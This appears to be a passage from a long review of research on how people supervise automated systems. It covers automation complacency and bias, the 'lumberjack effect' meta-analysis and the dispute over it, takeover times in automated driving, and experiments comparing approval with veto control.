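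It is less certain that "complacency" is a fair word for this. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also to supervise the automation. A missed fault stayed on the screen for only ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds, which sounds fairly diligent, would catch about a third of the faults. Detection rates alone can't show whether participants were complacent, because that also depends on how often they looked and how often they should have looked, given what the other tasks were worth. But both groups had the same instructions and the same ten seconds, so the constancy of the automation did change how people monitored it.

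In the experiment where the automation consistently caught 14 of 16 faults, participants still had two to catch every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a single failure in a whole session, which is closer to real supervision. Many participants who had other tasks to do missed it, and more missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and found the effect in experts as well as novices.

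People can also look at the right information and still follow a machine's wrong advice. In two experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise, 21% and 75% of participants acted on an aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake. Among participants who had checked everything, only a minority followed the bad advice. Some of that minority apparently weighed the evidence and decided the aid was right, while others seem to have looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. A display that only makes the evidence available would not help either group much.

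Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, suggest that supervisors also miss failures because their thoughts drift to unrelated matters. Declining vigilance, complacency and mind wandering are hard to tell apart from outside because each produces the same late or missing response, but they call for different remedies. Shorter watches might help with declining vigilance but would do little for a person who is busy with other work because they trust the machine.

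### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while everything works and makes it worse when the automation fails. This central finding is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect", from the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom published the meta-analysis, defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

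The experiments used different tasks and measures, and few reported the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the designs within each experiment, first by degree of automation. A design ranked higher if it did more at the same stage of the task or also covered a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as diagnosing a fault. They then ranked the same designs by how well people performed, and gave two designs a tied rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

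Kendall's tau, written τ, measures how well two such rankings agree. It is +1 if they match completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an experiment compares three designs, and people perform significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. Three designs make three pairs. In two of the pairs the more automated design wins, and the third pair is tied on performance, so

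τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

The analysts calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the results.

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of these results. The disadvantage after a breakdown rests on half as many experiments, five of which found it and four of which did not. The workload result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

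These averages measure how consistently the designs fall in order, not how far apart they are. A drop in successful takeovers from 90% to 85% and a drop from 90% to 20% can both yield a τ of −1. An experiment with too few participants to detect a difference counts as finding none. An experiment that compares only two designs can score only −1, 0 or +1, so it can pull the average further than one that compares more designs. Readers need the individual experiments to estimate how many seconds or errors another step of automation adds. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* observes that the out-of-the-loop problem remains difficult to quantify after decades of research.

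The meta-analysis also proposed a critical boundary between aids that analyse information and aids that choose an action. In the six experiments whose designs ranged from one type to the other, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The practical advice is to use automation to inform people but to be wary of letting it make decisions.

However, the −0.90 is the average of only two values, because two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both. In one of them, Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, students struggled to return to manual control only if their aid carried out actions as well as recommending them. The problems in that experiment therefore began one step later than the proposed boundary. The evidence that people recover badly when highly automated systems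 fail is reasonably good, but it does not yet show at what level of automation the problems start.

### The dispute over professional operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have made the sharpest criticism of this research. In their experience, models of levels of automation rarely predicted what trained crews did. For some twenty years, they had worked on realistic simulator studies of process control, many of them at the Halden Reactor Project. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists these studies as steps on a "road to disillusionment".

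In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They compared these four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators and found no visible trend in the values of τ for routine performance, which were −0.82, 0, 0, +1 and 0. They also doubted whether the ranking method could support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness, although they did not say exactly what was wrong with it.

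Their table is stronger evidence against the claimed benefit of automation for professionals than against the claimed cost. Only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, has a value for manual performance after a breakdown. That value is zero, but a single null result is weak evidence that experts are immune to the cost.

Another of the five even supports the opposite conclusion. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a simulator with aids for dealing with ice on the wings or tail. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots did better with an aid than without one when the aid's information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt their performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. This result shows the lumberjack pattern in professionals, but it does not appear in the table's columns for failure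 because the aid misled the pilots instead of breaking down.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the model directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room, while a computerised system gave them different amounts of help. More automation raised situation awareness, the opposite of the model's prediction. It did not reduce workload, and it did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures.

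Wickens and colleagues answered that the experiment had not tested their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the computerised procedures kept working, so participants still had the help they relied on, like a driver who meets a closed road with a working navigation system. A better aid might well make plant faults easier to handle. This is their best objection, because the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails.

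They also questioned the measure of awareness. Operators had to say how important various plant readings were at a given moment, and they could answer from general knowledge of the plant. An operator could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance in failures, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference. When the experimenters asked the operators about out-of-the-loop problems, the operators' ratings did follow the predicted trend.

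Some of these objections are stronger than others. A small sample could explain the lack of an effect on failures, but it cannot easily explain a significant rise in awareness. The operators' ratings show what they expected or felt, and people are not always good judges of their own readiness. On the main question, though, Wickens and colleagues are right that the crews never lost the aid. They accept that the meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings and say it is an open question whether its findings apply to complex work, a more modest position than the original advice to designers.

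According to Jamieson and Skraaning, David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the box experiment, concedes that individual experiments on levels of automation disagree, and he wants research to move towards realistic work. But he would refine the models with finer distinctions and keep using them in the meantime, because designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. They cite airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. This is a good argument against basing designs on such a scale, but it doesn't settle whether a pilot who has been watching takes over more slowly than one who has been flying.

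An experiment could settle much of this. Licensed crews would work with aids that differ in how much they automate, and the aid would sometimes stop and sometimes silently give a wrong step. The experimenters would measure how well the crews did routine work, how quickly and how well they took over, and whether they knew the plant's actual state just before the failure. If crews with the most automated aid recovered as well as the others, the lumberjack effect would not extend to licensed crews.

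Such an experiment would need many crews, because the 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found was 0.46 of a standard deviation. An experimenter would need about 75 crews in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. About 40 crews might be enough if every crew worked under both conditions and each crew's two scores were moderately correlated. Few experimenters could recruit that many licensed crews for a simulator study, which helps explain why the dispute has lasted.

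### What students in small simulations can show

Most of these experiments used a microworld, a simplified computer version of a complex job that a novice can learn within hours. The experimenter can assign people to different degrees of automation at random, make the same failure happen to all of them, and repeat it. If one group then recovers more slowly, the automation caused the difference. It is harder to establish cause from accident records, because airlines and power plants don't choose their automation at random.

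A microworld is much less informative about absolute numbers. The 12.1-second delay was measured in one simulation with its own aircraft speeds and display, so it can't be applied to a real control tower. Microworld experiments have also hardly been able to test Bainbridge's claim that expertise decays with disuse, because students who learned a skill that morning have had no time to lose it.

Expertise could change the results in either direction. Professionals know what normal operation looks like and may spot trouble sooner, and a crew can share the monitoring. But professionals may also have spent years with automation whose reliability hardly changes, and in the gauge experiments people missed the most faults when reliability stayed constant. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) moved from simple laboratory tasks to a complex control environment and found that workload fell as automation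 increased, even during disruptions, and that people performed most consistently at the highest level of automation. These results favour automation more than those of most microworld studies, but performing consistently during disruptions is different from recovering after the automation fails.

Researchers can find out how far students can stand in for professionals by testing both. The NRC carried out three large experiments in which novices performed simplified control-room tasks, then checked the findings by testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Novices are cheaper to test, so this approach uses them to narrow down the questions and saves the scarce operators for the most important ones.

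Even professionals in an excellent simulator expect something to go wrong, because they know they are there to deal with failures. Students in the air traffic experiment met six automation failures in 90 minutes, and those in the gauge experiment met at least two every ten minutes. A supervisor whose system fails once in several years is rarely reminded that it can fail. If people monitor less closely as failures become rarer, these experiments probably overstate how alert human supervisors are at work.

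## Takeover times in driving simulators and on test tracks

Researchers have measured intervention times more often in driving than in any other kind of supervised work. Participants usually already know how to drive, which avoids one weakness of the microworld experiments, where students supervised a job they had just learned.

Carmakers and regulators classify automated cars using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. This scale is separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At SAE Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to intervene at once. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road, and the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request.

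### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, the participant sits in a simulator and lets the car drive, often while playing a game or reading. Then something blocks the lane ahead, such as two crashed vehicles, and the car sounds a chime or shows a message asking the driver to take over. The time budget is usually the time left before the car would hit the obstacle. The most common budget is seven seconds, according to the 2019 review *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* by McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues.

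Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard if the car gives no request, to the driver's first control action. Most experimenters count a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. Before that, the driver also has to get hands and feet back to the controls, which can overlap with understanding the situation and deciding what to do. For example, a driver who is eating might decide to swerve before putting the food down.

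### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In one of the fastest, drivers took 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

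Zhang and colleagues analysed these times in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. Such a comparison can show cause and effect, but each one rested on at most 17 studies. They also correlated takeover times with the features of all 520 conditions. That uses far more data, but it can't separate features that tend to occur together, such as older participants and better simulators. Finally, they fitted a model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

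ln(mean takeover time) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + study effect + error.

Each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the study effect accounts for unrecorded differences between experiments. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, each feature multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The coefficient for holding a device is 0.231, so holding one makes the takeover about 26% longer (e^0.231 ≈ 1.26).

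The model's baseline is an urgent takeover from a Level 3 car that sounds an alert while the driver is doing a visual task with their hands free and has no other traffic to consider. The model estimates that this takeover takes 2.15 seconds on average. The right-hand column below shows how much each feature adds to or subtracts from that time.

| Feature | Average difference within experiments | Model's estimate |
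|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| A device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| A visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| An alert with sound, compared with a visual one or none | −1.41 s (visual only) | −0.51 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Not included |

The methods give the same direction for every effect but sometimes different sizes. The large figure for sound and the within-experiment figure for traffic each come from five or fewer experiments, so neither is precise.

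Holding a device delays takeover so much because the driver has to find somewhere to put it. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, also found that tasks occupying the eyes and mind lengthened takeovers, and that tasks occupying the hands as well lengthened them more. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable effect of purely auditory tasks. They suggest that drivers who might have to take over urgently should not be allowed to hold a device, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

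Vibrating alerts work about as well as audible ones, but a driver watching a film can easily miss a visual alert. Once a driver has noticed an alert, improving it further seems to help little. In one experiment that McDonald and colleagues review, combining several kinds of signal saved only 0.2 seconds over using one. Alerts that also indicated the hazard's location did not shorten takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' data, although they might help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

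Practice makes the overall average takeover time shorter than it would be for drivers who have to take over only once a year. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first.

### The slow tail

Collisions come mainly from unusually slow responses, which can't be seen in an average. A driver who takes over in two seconds instead of three gains little if the obstacle is seven seconds away. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore delay the slowest drivers by much more.

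In these experiments, the standard deviation is typically 40% of the mean. If that ratio always holds and response times follow the same lognormal shape as in the veto example, then with a mean of two seconds, about one driver in 3,500 will take longer than seven seconds to act. If a handheld game and a poor alert double the mean to four seconds, the share rises to one in 20. Most of that increase comes from the wider spread. If the mean had doubled but the standard deviation had stayed at 0.8 seconds, only about one driver in 580 would have taken longer than seven seconds.

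Even this calculation is optimistic, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. Experimenters leave such drivers out of the average, which makes the worst conditions look better than they are.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that slow responses did not all come from a few slow people, whom a carmaker could identify and warn earlier. Their simulated car drove itself around a bend until its steering developed a constant error, without any warning, and it began to drift off the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The experimenters tested each driver many times, varying the size of the error and therefore how long the car would take to leave the road.

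In Mole and colleagues' model, about 61% of the predicted variation is within the same driver from one trial to the next, and about 35% is between drivers. The sample was small, so these shares are approximate, but they suggest that a driver who responds quickly in one trial may be slow in the next. The drivers almost always kept the simulated car on the road, but when the researchers used the model to simulate plausible failures in real driving, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

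### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

The most consistent finding in this research is that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Across the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, with time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, each extra second of budget added about 0.27 seconds to the average takeover time. A budget ten seconds longer would therefore give the driver about 7.3 seconds of extra margin. For the silent failures that Mole and colleagues studied, each extra second added much more, about 0.64 seconds, so slower responses used up most of the added time.

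This complicates the veto formula, in which response time doesn't depend on the time budget. A designer can't measure how quickly people respond when they have five seconds and assume they will respond just as quickly when they have thirty.

One explanation is that drivers could act sooner but see no reason to. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, found an example in a simulator at the University of Iowa. Before a motorway exit, the car gave 30 seconds' notice in three ten-second stages: an information message, a caution and an urgent alert. A few drivers took over at 7.6 seconds on average. The largest group waited until 22.4 seconds, about 2.4 seconds after the urgent alert began. These drivers could evidently respond quickly and had chosen to wait. Similarly, in a US government test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues describe, drivers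 took 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert and 17 seconds to one that built up in stages.

The results on age fit this explanation. Older people are slower on simple reaction tests, yet Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. If takeover time depended mostly on how fast people can move and think, age should matter more.

But drivers who take longer to take over may be driving more safely. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared takeover requests that came five and seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers took over in an average of 2.1 seconds when they had five seconds' warning and 2.9 when they had seven. With only five seconds, they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers with seven seconds used at least part of the additional 0.8 seconds to choose a better response.

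Mole and colleagues offer a third explanation, for failures that come without a takeover request. Drivers may add up small signs of error until they have enough reason to act. A car that drifts slowly gives weaker signs, so the evidence takes longer to build up. If drivers reacted a fixed time after the failure, the time available would have no effect, and if they waited until the car was a fixed time from the road edge, they would use up every extra second. The actual figure of 0.64 lies between these two cases. With 4.7 seconds until the car leaves the road, the model's average driver takes over after about 2.7 seconds.

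All three explanations are probably right in different situations, and it matters to a designer which one applies. If drivers are postponing an easy action, a second, urgent alert will get most of them to take over. If they are checking their mirrors, the same alert may push them into a worse manoeuvre. If the failure is silent, there is no alert, and a longer time budget also makes the problem harder to see.

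### How long a time budget should be

Researchers do not agree on how much time drivers need to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied drivers who took over at their own pace. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), Eriksson and Stanton concluded that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. Drivers may therefore need much more time than an average takeover time of two or three seconds suggests.

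Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and argue that no fixed time budget can suit everyone. Drivers brake or swerve violently if the budget is too short, and if it is too long they may see no danger and dismiss the takeover request as a false alarm. They propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need at that moment and add a buffer. They calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, from the budgets that earlier experimenters recommended.

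The 6.0 seconds is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects which budgets researchers happened to test. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the experimenters recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one. Several had compared only two budgets, such as four and seven seconds. Finding that seven seconds works better than four shows that four is too short, but doesn't establish the best budget.

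Individual takeovers will also be hard to predict if most of the variation occurs within the same driver, as it did in Mole and colleagues' experiment. A camera that detects a phone in the driver's hand would help, because holding a phone has a large and consistent effect. Knowing the driver's age or usual speed of response would help much less.

### From the first action to good control

Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers act fastest when a crash is close and often brake or steer too hard. McDonald and colleagues found that shorter time budgets led to more crashes, harsher manoeuvres and less time to spare, even though drivers responded sooner. Drivers who had been doing another task tended to brake instead of steering around the obstacle, perhaps to give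 themselves time to think.

Drivers take much longer to steady the car than to touch the controls. In 2014, Merat and colleagues compared automation that switched off at regular intervals with automation that switched off when the driver had been looking away from the road for ten seconds. McDonald and colleagues treat the second arrangement as similar to a silent failure, and report that drivers needed about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully. These figures measure recovery instead of the first action, so they do not contradict an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. They also come from drivers who had to take over at a particularly bad moment, when they were looking away from the road.

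Schwarz and colleagues looked for the same delay in 20 drivers who were answering trivia questions on a tablet. After a cautionary request, the drivers pressed the brake or a button within 4.1 seconds on average. Their fine steering movements varied more than usual for up to 30 seconds, and many took over 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over, a driver may be poorly prepared for another hazard.

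The gaze result probably exaggerates the delay. Schwarz and colleagues measured the share of time a driver looked at the road ahead over a moving 17-second window, and treated 70% as normal. If each window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who had been staring at the tablet would need 12 seconds of looking only at the road to reach 70%. The steering result does not have this problem, but it comes from a visual comparison of how much the measurements varied. The experiment also did not include a second hazard, so it could not test whether these drivers would have missed one.

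There is still good reason to think that recovery takes longer than takeover. Two laboratories found that drivers' steering remained unsettled long after they had formally regained control. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure. McDonald and colleagues list nearly twenty measures of takeover quality, from crash rates to variation in lane position, and few studies use the same ones.

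### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

With takeover requests, drivers don't have to notice failures themselves, at least when the car can detect them. At Level 2, drivers have to notice trouble without a request, and regulators have relied on rules that keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether watching the road and holding the wheel are enough, using a real car on a test track in Sweden.

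Participants supervised what they believed was a highly reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle for 30 minutes. A safety driver in the back seat was secretly operating the car. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, either a large bag of rubbish or an inflatable car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

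The experimenters had told the drivers that the system had limits and that they were responsible for intervening. Most had also received classroom training that used objects in the lane as examples. When drivers looked away too long, the car reminded them to watch the road. These reminders kept their eyes on the road but did not make them intervene.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later reviewed the videos of the last seconds. The object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the vehicle in front, and reappeared about three seconds before impact. The typical driver looked surprised around 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but began to steer only one or two seconds before reaching it. About half of those who crashed never steered, and a third never put their hands on the wheel.

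Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference to how often they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to take their hands off. Drivers under the rule did not steer any earlier either. Pipkorn and colleagues note that the rule might still help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, since a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex. It might also keep people from picking up a phone.

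Crashing was linked to what drivers expected the car to do. All 21 who crashed reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, as did 25 of those who avoided the object. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. In a related analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. The drivers who crashed noticed the object in time but did not understand that they had to act.

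The link between trust and crashing is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the experimenters asked drivers about trust after the event. A driver who has just hit an inflatable car has an obvious reason to say they expected the system to stop. But the differences in timing don't depend on drivers' memories, and they show that many drivers watched the object come closer and waited.

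Attention still mattered, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. They were looking in the right place at the end, but they may already have stopped following the drive closely. A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found that drivers reacted later to hazards at Level 2 than when driving by hand, and had less time left before a collision.

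### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. A simulator lets experimenters stage a crash safely and repeat it exactly, but participants know they can't be hurt, which might make them slower than they would be on a road. Like crews in control-room simulators, they also expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them faster. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, every trial contained a steering error, though some were too small to matter.

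These influences work in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether simulators make drivers look too slow or too quick. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded in real cars. Ordinary owners may be slower, because people testing a prototype are likely to be watching for mistakes.

Test tracks make the danger feel more real, but Victor and colleagues' track was empty apart from the two cars, and a test leader sat behind the participant. Participants also had only thirty minutes of reliable driving, whereas an owner might have months to learn to trust a car. If experience strengthens the expectation that the car will act, more than 28% of owners might fail the same test. But owners who have seen their car make mistakes might do better.

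Research on long, dull drives is also limited. In one 40-minute simulated drive that McDonald and colleagues review, people detected fewer events and reacted more slowly over time, much as Mackworth's radar watchers did. Several other experiments found no effect of fatigue on takeover time, but few of these drives were as long as an ordinary night drive on a motorway.

Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects will probably hold on real roads, even if the exact number of seconds does not. For example, holding a phone should delay drivers' takeovers there too. But they decline to name a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme responses that fewer than one driver in 100,000 would have, such as when a driver is asleep at the wheel. The frequency of such responses can't be estimated from an average of alert volunteers.

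## Experiments comparing approval with veto

Many supervisors only say yes or no to what the machine is about to do, which looks easier than taking over a car and having to steer or brake. Under management by consent (level 5 on the ten-level scale), the machine waits for their approval, and under management by exception (level 6), it acts unless they veto the action in time. The experiments give less support than one might expect to the belief that approval is safer because nothing happens without a person's agreement.

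### What silence means

Suppose the research leader responds in time to a share r of her email agent's drafts, and stops a share d of the bad drafts among them. If the agent needs her approval, a bad draft goes out only when she responds and lets it through. If she has a veto, it goes out unless she responds and stops it:

P(bad draft goes out under approval) = r(1 − d)

P(bad draft goes out under veto) = 1 − rd

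Veto lets through more drafts than approval does, both good and bad. For each kind, the difference is 1 − r, the share she doesn't respond to in time, so the two designs would give the same results if she responded to every draft. If she responds to 90% of drafts and stops 80% of the bad ones among them, 18% of bad drafts go out under approval and 28% under veto.

Choosing between them therefore means choosing what happens to drafts that nobody has checked. Holding these back is better if

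bH > (1 − b)G,

where b is the share of drafts that are bad, H is the harm from sending a bad one, and G is the loss from holding back a good one. If one draft in 50 is bad, H has to be more than 49 times G. A careless answer to a journalist could easily do that much harm, but an inconvenient meeting time would not. G is small if a good draft only arrives late, and large if it arrives too late to be of any use.

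The length of the veto window changes r. A longer window gives a distracted supervisor a better chance to veto a draft, but the agent has to hold every draft until the window closes. A supervisor who approves promptly can release a good draft before a two-minute veto window would have closed.

All this assumes that people check equally carefully under both designs, which is doubtful.

### Two drone experiments that disagree

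Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had one operator control several simulated remotely operated vehicles in a search for targets, and varied the level of automation and the quality of the machine's advice. Management by consent worked clearly better than manual control or management by exception.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) got their best results from a veto. Twelve people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions. They had to destroy 19 targets on schedule while unexpected events forced them to change the plan, seven times in one session and 13 times in the other.

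Three people worked with each of four designs. The first group saw the schedule as a table, and the second saw it as a coloured timeline. The third had the timeline and the computer's suggestions for spreading out busy periods. All three groups had to arm and fire the weapons by hand. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action and let the operator cancel it.

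In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the group with suggestions, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Its drones also spent the least time waiting for attention. Across the experiment, 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed something. An estimate of the delay caused by approval will therefore be too low if it counts only review time, because a request also waits until somebody notices it.

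The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan left out level 5 because they considered it similar to the levels on either side, so they never tested a computer that proposed firing and waited for approval. The suggestions they tested were about the schedule and backfired for reasons that had little to do with approval. People who saw future busy periods highlighted kept asking to postpone deadlines and tried to rearrange the whole mission, while drones that needed immediate attention waited.

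The most serious mistake in the experiment was to destroy a target that new orders had removed from the list. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan write in their summary that the veto design led to more of these errors, and they later attribute this to complacency. The data hardly support either claim. Only eight such errors occurred in about 60 opportunities, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The two groups that had the timeline and fired by hand made fewer errors than the veto group, but the group with the table did about as badly as the veto group, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain its mistakes because it also fired by hand.

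The veto group correctly called off an arming or firing action 13 times, but used the veto box for only five of these. Otherwise they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. The experimenters took this as a sign that operators understood the situation well. Timing may also explain it, since the box appeared only in the last 30 seconds, while operators could change the plan as soon as the new order came in. In either case, a veto window matters less when people learn of the problem before the window opens.

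People with the veto had little attention to spare. They answered messages from commanders as slowly as people with the table did, perhaps because it takes effort to track actions one isn't carrying out.

### Wrong proposals that people accept

Approval protects people only if they can recognise a bad proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

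Pilots often failed to detect the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. For example, a pilot might accept a new altitude without realising that the automation would also change the speed. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting its behaviour. They already suspected from a survey of pilots that the type of conflict would matter, as they explain in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999).

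The pilots in this experiment formally controlled every action, but they could not have found the worst problems by reading the instruction more carefully. The research leader would be in the same position if she approved a well-written reply without knowing that the agent was about to copy it to a mailing list.

People also accept a machine's proposals when contrary evidence is on the same screen. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied automation bias, which means following a machine's advice or action instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

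In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka (1998) gave 80 students a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when gauges entered a red zone, and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

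| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The wrong instructions are a fair test of approval because nothing happened until the student pressed a button. Students still carried out 65% of them. If the research leader responded to 90% of her drafts and missed bad ones at the same rate as the students, about 59% of the bad drafts would go out under approval and 69% under veto. The default would still make a difference, but a much smaller one than better checking.

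Students underestimated the aid's accuracy and followed it anyway, so blind trust is not a good explanation for their errors. They guessed that it gave correct notice and instructions about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Despite these errors, the aid improved overall performance. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid was therefore worth using if all errors were equally bad, but not if an error on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as bad as an error on an ordinary event.

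### Seeing the machine's plan first

A proposal can also change how people think about the alternatives. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested this with 30 airline pilots, who rerouted flights around bad weather in four cases. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, but the computer showed them a recommended route at the start.

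In one case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route. Six of the ten pilots who sketched explored more than one specific route, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. Nine in ten pilots in each of those groups took the computer's route, but only two of the sketchers did. Most sketchers flew farther from the storm.

Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for this. Pilots who sketched their routes had to choose them one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the route turned towards the destination. There they could see how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and some began to wonder whether the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine.

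In another case, the computer treated the forecast as certain and made a bad recommendation, a route between two severe thunderstorms. Four of the ten pilots who saw this route at the start chose it, as did three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who only sketched. With groups this small, the difference between four and one could easily be due to chance.

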